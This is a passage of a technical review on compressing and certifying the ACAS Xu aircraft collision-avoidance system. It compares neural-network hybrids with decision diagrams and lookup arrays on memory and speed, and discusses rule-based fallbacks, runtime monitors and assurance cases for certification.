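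Boniol and colleagues list this as at least 65 MB for each of the five tables, but in the text they call it the overall requirement, so it may cover all five. Pagetti's results make it plausible that it does. With τ fixed at zero and both speeds free, 2.43 million boxes remained unproved across all five previous advisories for the better of the two networks with complete results. A box in five dimensions has ten bounds and takes up 40 bytes, so the list of boxes alone would need 97 MB, which is the same order of magnitude as Clavière's estimate for the whole controller.

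In either case, the hybrid's 65 MB should be compared with less than 944 MB, because fixing a parameter shrinks the table too. τ has the fewest values, ten, so fixing any one parameter leaves at most a tenth of each table, or 94 MB for one table and 472 MB for all five. The hybrid is therefore at most about seven times smaller than the data it replaces if the 65 MB covers all five tables, and less than a third smaller if it covers only one.

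Extending the hybrid to every value of τ could make it too large for the hardware. If the fixed parameter is τ and each of the other nine values needs as much memory as the first, the hybrid would need 650 MB even on the more favourable reading, while the flight management computer that Christensen and colleagues use as their benchmark has 512 MB.

Using one bit per box to record whether it is marked would reduce the memory for 36.784 million boxes from 97 MB to 4.6 MB. This is possible because every box lies on the grid, so its position in a fixed order identifies it. The safety net would still have to store the table's answers.

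Those answers could also be stored without a network. With one parameter fixed, each table has at most 9 million states. A list of the best advisory for each state, at one byte each, would take at most 9 MB per table, or 45 MB for all five. That is less than 65 MB, and the list would be exact at every grid point.

### Binary decision diagrams

Boniol and colleagues compress such a list much further with a binary decision diagram (BDD), a chart of yes-or-no tests that leads to an answer.

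Suppose a toy system has three yes-or-no inputs: whether the intruder is near, whether it is converging and whether it is fast. The system orders a turn if the intruder is near and also either converging or fast. A table for this rule has eight entries. A diagram needs only three tests:

1. Is the intruder near? If not, the answer is COC.
2. Is it converging? If so, the answer is a turn.
3. Is it fast? If so, the answer is a turn, and otherwise COC.

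The diagram is smaller because it skips tests that can't change the answer. Four of the table's eight entries describe intruders that are not near, and a single test covers them all. Diagrams also save space when two paths lead to the same remaining tests, because they store those tests once and point both paths to them.

The order of the tests affects how many the diagram needs. If the toy diagram tests first whether the intruder is converging and then whether it is near, it needs four tests. The "near" test has to appear twice because the next step depends on the answer to the first test.

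#### From the table to a diagram

To apply this to ACAS Xu, Boniol and colleagues number the grid values of each input and write the numbers in binary. τ and the two speeds take four bits each, and range, bearing and relative heading take six each. Each state is therefore a 30-bit string, and each test in the diagram checks one bit.

The grid points are encoded with a Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ in only one bit. In ordinary binary, going from 3 to 4 changes 011 to 100, so all three bits change. In a Gray code, the same step changes 010 to 110, so only the first bit changes. Neighbouring grid points usually have the same advisory, so giving them similar bit strings makes it more likely that they can share parts of the diagram.

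The team then builds a diagram for each advisory. Each diagram returns "yes" for exactly the states where the table gives that advisory. Software reorders the bits to make the diagrams smaller. For the table with strong right as the previous advisory, this cut the number of tests from 902,180 to 483,638.

The team also checked that every state belongs to exactly one advisory. It could then discard the largest of the five diagrams, since a state that matches none of the other four must have the remaining advisory. It converted the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C code and compared the code's answers with every entry in the tables.

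These are the sizes for one ACAS Xu table. The rows for lists of advisories are calculated from the table's 89.8 million states.

| Representation | Memory per table | Same advisory at every grid point? | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 MB | Yes | Exact |
| List of advisories, one byte each | 90 MB | Yes | None |
| List of advisories, three bits each | 34 MB | Yes | None |
| Networks alone | 0.5 MB | No | Estimates |
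| Decision diagram | 1.8 to 2.8 MB | Yes | None |

The five diagrams together take up 11.9 MB, about 400 times less than the original tables. Much of this reduction comes from dropping the costs, which alone makes a table about ten times smaller. The diagrams are 32 to 50 times smaller than a list that stores the same advisories in one byte each.

The diagrams are about five times larger than the 45 networks. But the networks need a safety net, and even with one parameter fixed, the hybrid's estimated size is already more than five times that of the complete set of diagrams. The diagrams also need no training or solver, and they round values between grid points to the nearest grid point, exactly as the table does.

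### DLR's hybrids and a plain array

Christensen and colleagues give the sizes of their hybrids for HCAS and VCAS. The lower rows of this table are calculated from the number of grid points. A plain array stores the advisories in grid order, so an entry's position identifies its state and the array doesn't need to store coordinates.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
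| Backup lookup table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| **Whole hybrid** | **4.76 MiB** | **222.83 MiB** |
| All scores, four bytes each | 41 MiB | 1,252 MiB |
| Plain array of advisories, one byte each | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |
| Plain array, three bits (HCAS) or four bits (VCAS) each | 0.77 MiB | 17.4 MiB |

A one-byte array is 2.3 times smaller than the hybrid for HCAS and 6.4 times smaller for VCAS. It gives the same advisories at every grid point and doesn't require 77 or 269 hours of training.

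Christensen and colleagues report a memory reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS, but they compare both hybrids with the 4 GiB they give for ACAS X, which is much larger than the HCAS and VCAS tables. The hybrids, which no longer contain the scores, are about nine times (HCAS) and six times (VCAS) smaller than the full sets of scores for those systems.

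#### A better format for the corrections

The VCAS hybrid is large mainly because of how it stores its corrections. Christensen and colleagues used a k-d tree, which arranges points by their coordinates so that a program can search them quickly. Each VCAS entry in their implementation takes up about 280 bytes. (An ordinary Python dictionary took three times as much memory, 677 MiB in total.) The coordinates and the advisory need only 17 bytes, and the team estimates that storing just those would shrink the VCAS hybrid to about 20 MiB. Based on their figures, it would be even smaller, about 15 MiB, since 813,500 entries of 17 bytes take up 13.2 MiB and the networks another 1.4 MiB.

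At 15 to 20 MiB, the hybrid would be smaller than the one-byte array and about the same size as the packed one. The team also proposes storing a grid position in each entry instead of coordinates, which could shrink the hybrid further. A position among four million points takes 22 bits and one of nine advisories takes four, so an entry fits into four bytes. The whole VCAS hybrid would then need about 4.5 MiB, a quarter of the packed array's size, so it can save memory even when only the advisories matter.

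HCAS is different because each of its networks takes up 84 kB, while a list of all the advisories it has to reproduce takes up 54 kB at one byte per advisory. Even a network of this size that made no errors would save no memory. Smaller networks or fewer bits per weight could save memory, but the team would have to repeat the sweep because either change could alter the advisories.

Networks should be able to save more memory on the much larger tables of the real ACAS Xu. A 53 kB network is far smaller than the 9 MB list of advisories it would replace, so the hybrid's size depends almost entirely on how many corrections it needs.

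### What the costs are worth

Plain arrays and decision diagrams do not store costs, which ACAS Xu needs when there are several intruders. Regression networks estimate all five costs for every state, and a full set of networks takes up only 2.4 to 5.1 MB. The case for a hybrid is much stronger when a system needs costs, because the alternative is the original 4.7 GB of tables.

This defence doesn't apply to DLR's hybrids, because their one-hot networks and backup tables don't store costs either. They provide the same information as a plain array, so they should be compared with it on size.

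The defence is only partial for regression networks, because the 2021 proofs do not bound the error in the costs. A safety net that returns costs is also larger than one that returns advisories, because each grid point needs ten bytes for five costs but at most one byte for an advisory.

Boniol and colleagues estimate that adding costs to the diagrams would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams substantially larger. Costs also vary from one state to the next even where the advisory stays the same, so less of each diagram could be shared. They suggest handling large uniform regions separately, such as those where the advisory is always COC, to make room for the costs.

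A designer could also combine the two methods, using the diagrams to give the exact advisory for a single intruder at a known position and regression networks to estimate costs for everything else. Together they would need 14 to 17 MB for all values of τ and both speeds. The combination would replace the safety net, but the estimated costs would still have no guarantee.

### Speed

Boniol and colleagues timed the networks and the diagrams on 10 million random states, using the table for strong right. They ran the networks without a check module or safety net. Times are in microseconds.

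| Computer | Networks, average | Networks, longest | Diagram, average | Diagram, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop (Intel Core i7) | 1.6 | 3,010 | 0.45 | 2,640 |
| BeagleBone Green | 514 | 16,358 | 7.4 | 5,786 |
| BeagleBone X15 | 72 | 5,267 | 2.9 | 1,064 |
| RISC-V board | 279 | 4,574 | 5.4 | 404 |
| Kria KR260 | 199 | 1,400 | 3.1 | 188 |
| ZCU102 (FPGA) | not tested | not tested | 1.4 | 2.2 |

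On the four embedded boards, the diagram was on average 25 to 70 times faster than the network. A network performs about 13,000 multiplications for every state, while a diagram runs at most 32 tests for each advisory it checks.

The longest times are probably due more to the computers than to the methods. Even 128 tests, enough to check four advisories, should not take several milliseconds, so the operating system likely interrupted the program. The team ran the diagram without an operating system on the FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, and the longest time was 2.2 microseconds. However, the diagram used more than 70% of the chip's 4 MB of built-in memory, so all five diagrams would not fit at once.

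Some of the other measurements look doubtful. The shortest network time on the desktop was 0.009 microseconds, far too short for 13,000 multiplications, so some calls may have returned without running a network. If so, the networks' true average times are higher. The original table took 123 microseconds on average, which is very slow for reading a few numbers from memory, so the program may have been fetching parts of the table from disk.

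Christensen and colleagues timed their complete hybrids, including the search for a stored correction. On a workstation processor, HCAS took 20.2 microseconds per decision and VCAS took 46.4. With a graphics processor, the times rose to 33.2 and 57.3 microseconds, because moving the data to it and back took longer than the time it saved on such small networks. All four times are far shorter than the one-second cycle, but a workstation is much faster than the computer on a small drone.

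Certification also requires an upper limit on running time, which measurements can't provide. Pagetti presents such limits for a decreasing128 network, calculated by a program that analyses the compiled code. With C code from ACETONE, a code generator built for certification, one evaluation took 533,767 processor cycles on an ARM Cortex-A15. The calculated limit was 6.1 million cycles, although for a different ARM processor. Code from another generator, Keras2C, took twice as long when measured but had a limit six times as high, because the analysis could not determine which layer each function call would run and used the slowest layer for every call.

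At a billion cycles per second, one evaluation takes about half a millisecond by the ACETONE measurement and 6.1 milliseconds by the limit, so it fits easily into a second. But 30 intruders with ten possible positions each would require 300 evaluations, which would take 0.16 seconds by the measurement and 1.8 seconds by the limit. An engineer who had to rely on the limit could not show that the system always finishes within a second.

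The diagrams would be fast enough for 300 evaluations, but they can't handle such an encounter because they lack costs. For one intruder at a known position, the system needs only one evaluation per second, so even the slowest network time in Boniol and colleagues' tests, 16 milliseconds, would be short enough.

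## Fallbacks based on rules instead of tables

A full-size hybrid controller uses most of its memory for the fallback, so a fallback without a stored table could be much smaller. A rule might forbid clear of conflict (COC) when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. This rule needs only a few inequalities, and the controller uses the network's advisory unless it breaks the rule. However, such rules usually forbid an action without specifying what the system should do instead.

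### Reordering the network's scores

Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, add a final layer that checks the network's five scores against a list of properties and rearranges the scores if they break one. In their version, the advisory with the highest score is chosen.

Each property combines a condition on the inputs with a requirement on the order of the scores. One of the ten ACAS Xu properties from Katz and colleagues applies when

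- the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away,
- its bearing is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead,
- its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, which is almost head-on, and
- the ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more.

In that region COC must not have the highest score. Nine of the ten properties have this form. The tenth limits the value of the COC score, and the layer can't enforce that limit because it only controls the order of the scores.

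For each input, the layer works as follows:

1. If the scores satisfy every property that applies, it returns them unchanged.
2. Otherwise, it lists the combinations of requirements that would satisfy all those properties, starting with the ones that let the network's top advisory stay on top.
3. It represents each combination as a graph, with an arrow from each advisory that must score higher to the one that must score lower. A cycle in the graph means that no order can meet the requirements, so the layer takes the first combination without a cycle.
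4. It sorts the advisories to fit that graph and hands out the network's own five scores again in the new order.

Leino and colleagues give an example with a distant, much slower intruder, where COC must not have the lowest score. The layer meets this requirement by placing COC above weak right:

| | COC | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's scores | 100 | 900 | 300 | 140 | 500 |
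| Corrected scores | 300 | 900 | 140 | 100 | 500 |

Weak left is the selected advisory both before and after the correction. Leino and colleagues prove that the correction always preserves the network's selected advisory if any permitted order allows it. They also prove that the corrected scores satisfy every applicable property unless the properties contradict each other. Neither proof depends on the network's weights, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating any verification, whereas the box method needs a new proof after each retraining.

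#### When the top advisory is forbidden

If the network ranks COC first in the head-on region, the layer has to replace it, and the sorting method moves the network's second choice to first place. That choice comes from the same network that has just made an error, and the property doesn't specify whether a left or right turn is better.

This property also applies too late to help. The aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so even at 1,800 feet they are less than a second apart. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship only about 20 feet sideways.

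Properties can also conflict. If one requires COC to score above weak left and another requires the reverse, every combination has a cycle and the layer returns no scores. Leino and colleagues write that an unmanned system can't abort its computation in flight. The nine ACAS Xu properties never conflict, but anyone adding more would first have to check for conflicts, including at points where two regions only touch.

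A property can also conflict with the correct advisory. One of the nine properties allows only COC or weak left in its region. If the table had strong left somewhere in that region, the layer would override a network that correctly output strong left.

#### The ACAS Xu experiment

Of the 45 public ACAS Xu networks, 36 violate at least one of the nine properties. With the correction layer added, all 45 satisfy them. Leino and colleagues compared this with ART, a training method that penalizes violations. ART also made all 45 networks satisfy the properties, but the retrained networks gave the original advisory at only about 94% of test points, compared with 100% for the correction layer.

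That 100% means only that the layer didn't change the advisory at any of the 225,000 test points (5,000 random points per network), because the test used the original networks' own advisories as the correct answers. If the other networks disagree with the current table as often as the five that Boniol and colleagues checked, the networks' advisories probably differed from the table's at thousands of the test points, and the layer corrected none of them.

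The layer added an average of 0.26 milliseconds per input on a workstation with a graphics processor, which made predictions take up to eight times as long. In tests with artificial data, the average added time grew with the number of outputs but hardly changed with the number of properties or the depth of the network. In the worst case, however, the number of combinations to check multiplies with each additional property that applies to the same input.

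Like Property 1, the guarantee holds only for a single known state and can fail when ACAS Xu averages scores over several possible states. Suppose two states are equally likely. COC scores 90 in both, a left turn scores 100 in the first and 0 in the second, and a right turn scores 0 in the first and 100 in the second. COC does not have the highest score in either state, but its average is 90 and each turn's is 50, so the system would issue COC even though it is forbidden in both states.

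### Regions where an advisory is provably safe

The ten properties came from the developers' judgement about sensible behaviour. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues instead derived their rules from how aircraft move. They worked with the ACAS X developers on ACAS Xa, which issues vertical advisories.

Each advisory has a safe region, the set of encounters in which following the advisory can't lead to a near mid-air collision. This holds if the system knows both positions exactly, neither aircraft turns, and the intruder keeps a constant speed and climb rate. The pilot must also start complying within a set delay and with at least a set acceleration, which is a quarter of gravity for most advisories.

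For example, suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude and closing at 800 feet per second. The ownship needs to gain 100 feet. It receives an order to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and the pilot reacts at once. The ownship gains 39 feet in the 3.1 seconds it takes to reach that rate, and the remaining 61 feet take another 2.4 seconds. In those 5.6 seconds the intruder comes 4,440 feet closer, and it must still be 500 feet away horizontally at the end. The climb is therefore provably safe if the intruder starts more than about 4,940 feet away.

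If the intruder were 200 feet higher, the ownship would have to climb 300 feet to pass above it, and the limit would rise to about 11,300 feet. At a range of 8,000 feet, a monitor based on the safe regions would then reject the climb but allow a descent.

COC needs a different test because it doesn't tell the pilot what to do. Jeannin and colleagues count COC as safe if some other advisory will still be safe one second later, when the system can next issue an advisory.

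They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion, to prove that no near mid-air collision can occur if every advisory is issued inside its safe region. They then compared the regions with the ACAS Xa table at all 648.6 billion combinations of grid values. With an assumed three-second delay, the table's advisory was outside its safe region at 2.3% of points even though a safe alternative existed. The other 97.7% include both points with safe advisories and points where no advisory was provably safe.

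Not all of the 2.3% are mistakes, because the model assumes that the pilot follows one advisory forever, while ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advisory later. But some cases did reveal faults. In one, an advisory not to climb put the ownship on a collision course that it would otherwise have avoided. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to inaccurate timing estimates in the table, which the developers then began to improve. A fallback built from part of the table would have had the same fault.

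### Checking networks against the safe regions

A control envelope is a set of rules that allows only provably safe actions. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method that uses such an envelope to verify a network before flight. The method takes an envelope already proved safe and derives the condition that the network must choose an advisory the envelope allows in every state from which the aircraft can still stay safe. If a solver proves that the network meets this condition, the envelope's safety proof also applies to the network, for encounters of any length.

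The condition contains squares and products because it describes accelerating aircraft, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. The team's tool therefore replaces these terms with linear approximations and checks any suspected counterexample against the exact formula. It also groups related cases, which cut the number of queries from as many as 39 trillion to about 19,000.

Teuber and colleagues used the safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues to test eight VCAS networks, one for each previous advisory except COC. The intruder was always in level flight.

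| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Unsafe regions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Proved safe | 0.35 | None |
| Do not descend | Proved safe | 0.28 | None |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Refuted | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Refuted | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthened descent, 1,500 ft/min | Refuted | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthened climb, 1,500 ft/min | Refuted | 4.89 | 11,323 |
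| Strengthened descent, 2,500 ft/min | Refuted | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthened climb, 2,500 ft/min | Refuted | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one of the unsafe cases, the ownship is following a climb advisory from the system when the network issues a descend advisory. A near mid-air collision occurs six seconds later.

The two positive results show only that the vertical maneuvers the networks advise are safe when the intruder flies level. When the team let the intruder climb or descend, even a partial search found counterexamples for both networks. The analysis also ignores COC, so a network that always returned COC would pass. The proofs therefore don't show that the networks advise a maneuver whenever one is needed. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert later extended both proofs to rounded arithmetic.

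### From safe regions to a guard in flight

One way engineers could use an envelope in flight is to find the network's unsafe regions beforehand and give them to a backup, much as the hybrid controller does with its marked boxes. VerSAILLE supports this because it lists every unsafe region. In a test with a network that controls a car's distance from the car ahead, about 3% of inputs led to unsafe actions. After Teuber and colleagues retrained the network on those regions, the only unsafe area left was a tiny one at almost no distance from the car ahead. They suggest leaving that area to an emergency brake. They have not done this for VCAS, where the six refuted networks have almost 114,000 unsafe regions in total.

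The other way is to check each advisory against the formula as the system issues it, which requires no stored regions. Jeannin and colleagues proposed such a check to the ACAS X developers; it would replace any advisory that failed with another, safe action. They also proposed penalizing unsafe advisories when computing the table, or adding a penalty to its scores in flight. In 2015 all three ideas were still under discussion. Julian and Kochenderfer later tried penalties of this kind on networks inspired by ACAS X. They showed that adding penalties in flight, or reducing the penalty for alerting, could make a network provably safe within assumed limits on how the aircraft move.

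*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that overrides a learned controller while it runs. In the paper's example, a train must stop before a certain point. The controller may accelerate only if the train could still brake in time afterwards. Otherwise the guard applies the brakes. Designers have to prove that the guard always has at least one safe action available. The guard can also measure unknown quantities, such as how well the brakes work, and loosen its limits as the estimates improve. It keeps the total probability of failure within a fixed bound, such as one in a million.

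One of their tests used a simulated version of ACAS X. There were no crashes in training or testing, and the guard added at most 15% to the computing time during training. The guard is the closest anyone has come to a working envelope guard for the ACAS X family, but it protected a controller that was learning in a simulator, not the compressed ACAS Xu networks.

The existing envelope has two problems when applied to ACAS Xu. It assumes that neither aircraft turns, but ACAS Xu's horizontal advisories consist of turns, so engineers would need a new model and new proofs. Also, sometimes no advisory is safe. When two aircraft meet head-on and are already too close, the envelope rejects every advisory, but the system still has to choose one.

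### Predicting the flight path on board

Another kind of monitor predicts where the aircraft could go next and intervenes before it gets into trouble. Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*, outline one in a position paper funded by the FAA. The monitor would work in three steps:

1. It computes every position the aircraft could reach over the next 5 to 20 seconds. A full calculation is too slow in flight, so the monitor looks up the possible displacement for the current speed and acceleration in small precomputed tables.
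2. It compares those positions with safety rules, such as staying inside a boundary, and measures how much margin is left.
3. If the aircraft might break a rule, it warns the vehicle's control system or switches to a backup controller.

A second guard runs the learned model many times with slightly altered inputs and some neurons randomly switched off, then takes a majority vote. This can reveal an uncertain decision, but it doesn't guarantee a correct one, because most of the runs can be wrong.

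Looking further ahead gives more warning but also more false alarms. A drone flying at 50 feet per second that can speed up or slow down by 5 feet per second every second will travel 190 to 310 feet in 5 seconds and 250 to 750 feet in 10 seconds. Looking 10 seconds ahead, an obstacle 700 feet away would trigger an alarm even if the drone was about to slow down.

Baheri and colleagues' safety argument depends on the monitor detecting every violation in time and on a backup that provably avoids it. They also leave out intruders that are neither controllable nor predictable, which are the ones ACAS Xu most needs to handle. Their plan uses a learned model that keeps aircraft apart by changing their speed, rather than ACAS Xu. They had built an eight-rotor drone for flight tests with simulated intruders but had not yet run them.

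Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues studied ACAS Xu itself in *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*. Before flight, they computed the positions that the ownship could reach under the network's advisories when its position sensor is noisy. They assumed that the intruder never manoeuvres, and nothing in their design overrides the network.

*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center and warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The team proved that the monitors' C code was correct and supplied test evidence that the monitors used limited time and memory and would not crash. These monitors only raise alerts. They do not choose a replacement action, which is a harder problem.

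A monitor that intervenes too often also makes a system less useful. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies camera-based aircraft landing, concludes that systems with individual monitors are not yet available often enough for safety-critical use. Switching to the table fallback does not reduce availability in this way.

### Rules and tables compared

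| | Extract of the table | Correction layer | Safe envelope | Path prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What engineers must specify | Nothing beyond the standard table | Forbidden orders of the scores | How both aircraft move and how the pilot or autopilot responds | The aircraft's motion, safety rules and a backup controller |
| What it guarantees | The table's advisory at grid points, or one from within a grid step | The listed properties, for one known state | No near mid-air collision, if the aircraft move as assumed | No broken rule, if the warning comes in time and the backup works |
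| Memory besides the network | About 0.2 MB for one pair of speeds, probably tens of megabytes for all speeds | Less than 1 kB for nine properties | A few formulas | Small tables of displacements |
| What happens when triggered | Returns the table's advisory | Reorders the scores, or returns nothing if properties conflict | Replaces the advisory with a safe one, if any exists | Warns, or switches to the backup |
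| Progress so far | Built and verified for one pair of speeds and for simplified systems | Built and tested on the 45 ACAS Xu networks | Used offline for vertical systems; guard tested in simulation | Only proposed for collision avoidance |

Rules need much less memory than tables. Any of them would add little to the few megabytes that the networks take up, while Clavière estimates that a hybrid with a table would need about 65 MB. The difference is smaller for the decision diagrams, which need only 11.9 MB.

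A rule-based fallback supports a much weaker claim about the network than a table does. Outside the regions that the rules cover, and often inside them, the network can depart from the table without triggering the fallback. A manufacturer could no longer rely on the table's approval and would have to justify both the rules and everything the network does when no rule is triggered.

An envelope offers evidence that the aircraft will stay apart, which agreement with the table can't. It could also check a hybrid controller's final advisory, whether that came from the network or the safety net. But if the envelope overrode the table, the controller would no longer behave like the standardised system, even where the new advisory was safer.

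## The assurance case for the hybrid controller

To judge whether the controller is fit to fly, a regulator needs a list of boxes where the network agrees with the table, as well as reasons to believe that the list is complete and that agreement with the table is the right thing to check. The 2021 team gave these reasons in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it.

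Developers of aircraft software normally follow standards such as DO-178C. According to a report by the research institute SRI International, such standards mostly specify what evidence to produce, whereas an assurance case also has to state the argument. Stating the argument can make an assurance case easier to adapt to a new technique. In 2021, DO-178C covered the check module and the safety net, and DO-254 covered the hardware, but no standard covered neural network training.

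### The notation

The team drew its argument as a diagram, using a notation from the European research project RESSAC. This notation derives from the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who analysed how people justify claims in ordinary debate. The notation has six kinds of element. The examples here are illustrative.

| Element | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A conclusion, or a step towards one | The controller never uses the network in a box where it can be wrong |
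| Evidence | A document from testing or analysis | Solver results for every box |
| Reasoning | Why the evidence supports the claim | The boxes cover the whole input space |
| Backing | Why the reasoning is reliable | A mathematical proof that the solver's method is sound |
| Defeater | A circumstance in which the claim might be false | The solver's program rounds its numbers |
| Context | Definitions and limits | Both speeds fixed, τ at zero |

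Developers can record an objection as a defeater and then answer it. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, requires an argument to be indefeasible, meaning that its developers have dealt with every objection they can think of and don't expect new information to overturn it. They would need to answer the rounding example, for instance by including a safety margin in the proofs.

RESSAC was the European industry's contribution to Overarching Properties, an FAA initiative that offers an alternative to the existing standards. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) explains how to build arguments based on these properties. The two that matter most for ACAS Xu are "intent", which means that the written definition of the system's behaviour matches what people want from it, and "correctness", which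 means that the product follows the definition. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies the Overarching Properties approach to another learned component.

### The full case and its three published fragments

The whole argument has 120 elements and follows ARP4754A, a standard for developing aircraft systems. Under this standard, engineers assess the severity of each possible failure and set a development assurance level, which determines how rigorous the work must be. For ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, the FAA treats a missing or incorrect advisory as a hazardous failure. According to Maggard (2023), in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, developers must then meet level B of DO-178C, the second strictest of its five levels.

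The assurance case aims to show that the hybrid controller meets its system and safety requirements and that its developers worked with enough discipline to keep errors unlikely. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* presents three fragments of the argument, on requirements, robustness and validation.

#### Requirements

The requirements fragment has one claim about what the controller must do and another, which the paper doesn't develop, about how well it must perform. The performance claim would presumably cover speed, and the calculated limit on a network's running time could make it hard to support when there are many intruders.

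The functional part of the assurance case defines correct behaviour as matching the table's decisions and sets a requirement for each component. The safety net must return the table's advisory, the check module must switch in the right boxes, and the network must satisfy Property 1 wherever the controller uses it.

This derivation has a gap because Property 1 lets the controller depart from the table in boxes whose corners have different advisories. Accepting any corner's advisory in those boxes is a judgement about safety. It could be made a separate claim, supported by evidence that moving a border between advisories by up to one grid step does no harm.

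#### Robustness

The robustness fragment adapts an argument pattern, a reusable template with blanks for the details of a particular system. Picardi, Paterson and colleagues developed such patterns in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* and first applied them to medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. One claim in these patterns is that developers have identified the real-world situations in which a model is not robust. The 2021 version also requires them to mitigate those situations.

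Developers of a network that diagnoses eye disease can list the weaknesses they find, but they can't know that the list is complete. For ACAS Xu, the argument can cover every case:

1. Neighbouring grid values divide the input space into boxes with no gaps between them.
2. For each box, the verification tools either prove Property 1 or do not.
3. The check module sends every encounter in an unproved box to the safety net.
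4. The safety net holds the table's values for those boxes, so it returns the table's advisory.

The first step is simple arithmetic. The second depends on the solvers being sound, and the last two concern ordinary software that developers can test under DO-178C. Developers would also have to check that the onboard list of boxes matches the solvers' results.

The published evidence supports this argument only for τ = 0 and one pair of speeds. The boxes also describe the values that reach the controller, which can differ from the actual encounter. "Real-world situations", as Picardi and colleagues use the term, would include a faulty sensor, so the full case needs separate claims about the parts of ACAS Xu that estimate positions.

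Picardi and colleagues also want a separate assurance team to build its own test data and hide it from the developers. Hidden data would be of little use here, since the network is supposed to memorise the table. But an independent team could repeat the verification with different software, which would help reveal a bug in the solvers.

#### Validation

Verification shows that a product meets its requirements, while validation shows that the requirements are the right ones. The 2021 team raises the defeater that using standardised data may not be enough to demonstrate conformity, so ACAS Xu may need extra validation work even though the authorities have recognised the table. Developers can't trace a weight in a network back to the requirement it implements, as they can with a line of conventional code, so Property 1 might leave out something important without anyone noticing.

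In response, the team simulated encounters to compare how the hybrid controller and the real table behave in operation. Such tests can reveal problems that checking single states would miss, such as the extra reversals that Julian and colleagues found. They might also show whether the small departures that Property 1 permits add up over an encounter.

The paper gives no results from these tests, and its conclusion lists simulation and reachability analysis among the evidence that the team still planned to add. A convincing comparison would have to be large. In the simulations by Julian and colleagues, the probability *p* of a near mid-air collision was about 1.45 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter. Suppose engineers want to detect a 10% difference between two systems at two standard errors. With *N* separate encounters for each system, they need

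0.1*p* = 2√(2*p*/*N*)

which gives *N* = 800/*p*, or about 5.5 million. They would need fewer if both systems flew the same encounters, because most of the outcomes would be identical.

A comparison with the table is only part of validation, because it tests only whether Property 1 is a good enough substitute for the table. According to Pagetti, ACAS Xu is intended to keep the intruder out of a protected envelope around the ownship. To validate the controller against that purpose, engineers would have to count how often intruders enter the envelope, whichever controller is in use.

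### Reusable patterns for a draft standard

Five of the ten authors extended the case in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022). The paper organises the argument around a planned standard for machine learning in aviation, which a joint EUROCAE and SAE working group (WG-114/G-34) was still drafting. The 2021 case had no standard to follow for the learned component itself, because ARP4754A deals with whole systems. The new standard is meant to fill that gap for both airborne and ground equipment.

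The 2022 paper turns the argument into patterns that support compliance with the draft's objectives, then applies them to ACAS Xu using evidence from the networks' development. For example, the general form of the robustness claim might be that developers have used [a method] to find every situation in which [a model] fails [its requirement], and that [a mitigation] handles those situations. For ACAS Xu, the blanks become the verification tools, the network, Property 1 and the safety net. Developers of a camera-based landing system could use the same pattern, but they would have great difficulty showing that they had found every failure.

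Gabreau and colleagues describe their paper as a free interpretation of the working group's draft that reflects only their own view, though some of them are active members of the group. They warn that parts of the argument may have to change to fit the final standard, as the group had not published anything at that point. A manufacturer could use the patterns as a starting point but couldn't claim that a regulator had agreed to accept them.

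### Why the table makes a good requirement

Both papers treat the table as the reference for correct behaviour, and the main advantage of doing so is completeness. Katz and colleagues had checked ten properties, but the 2021 team objects that these have no explicit link to the ACAS Xu standard and are not enough for certification.

Most of the properties cover very little of the networks' input space. The one for head-on encounters applies to about one part in 40 million, calculated by multiplying its shares of the five input ranges. These encounters are dangerous, so the property matters more than its volume suggests, but it only rules out clear of conflict (COC), and a turn in the wrong direction would satisfy it. The lookup table, by contrast, gives an advisory for every grid point.

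Without such a reference, developers need a different argument. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) includes a template for evaluating a system without ground truth, when nobody can say what the right output is.

The standard also allows different implementations. Its second volume gives manufacturers as much freedom as possible while "ensuring the intended output", according to the scope statement in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec. The volume doesn't cover how the designers optimised the tables, so a manufacturer who treats the tables as the requirement gets their outputs but no explanation of them.

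The claim that authorities recognise the table rests on the approval of the standard. A joint committee of RTCA, the US standards organisation, and EUROCAE met in September 2020 to approve it, with a government representative present and no formal objections from the review (RTCA, 2021). The approval shows broad consensus among experts, but it isn't a regulator's permission to install the equipment.

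### The properties that the tables violate

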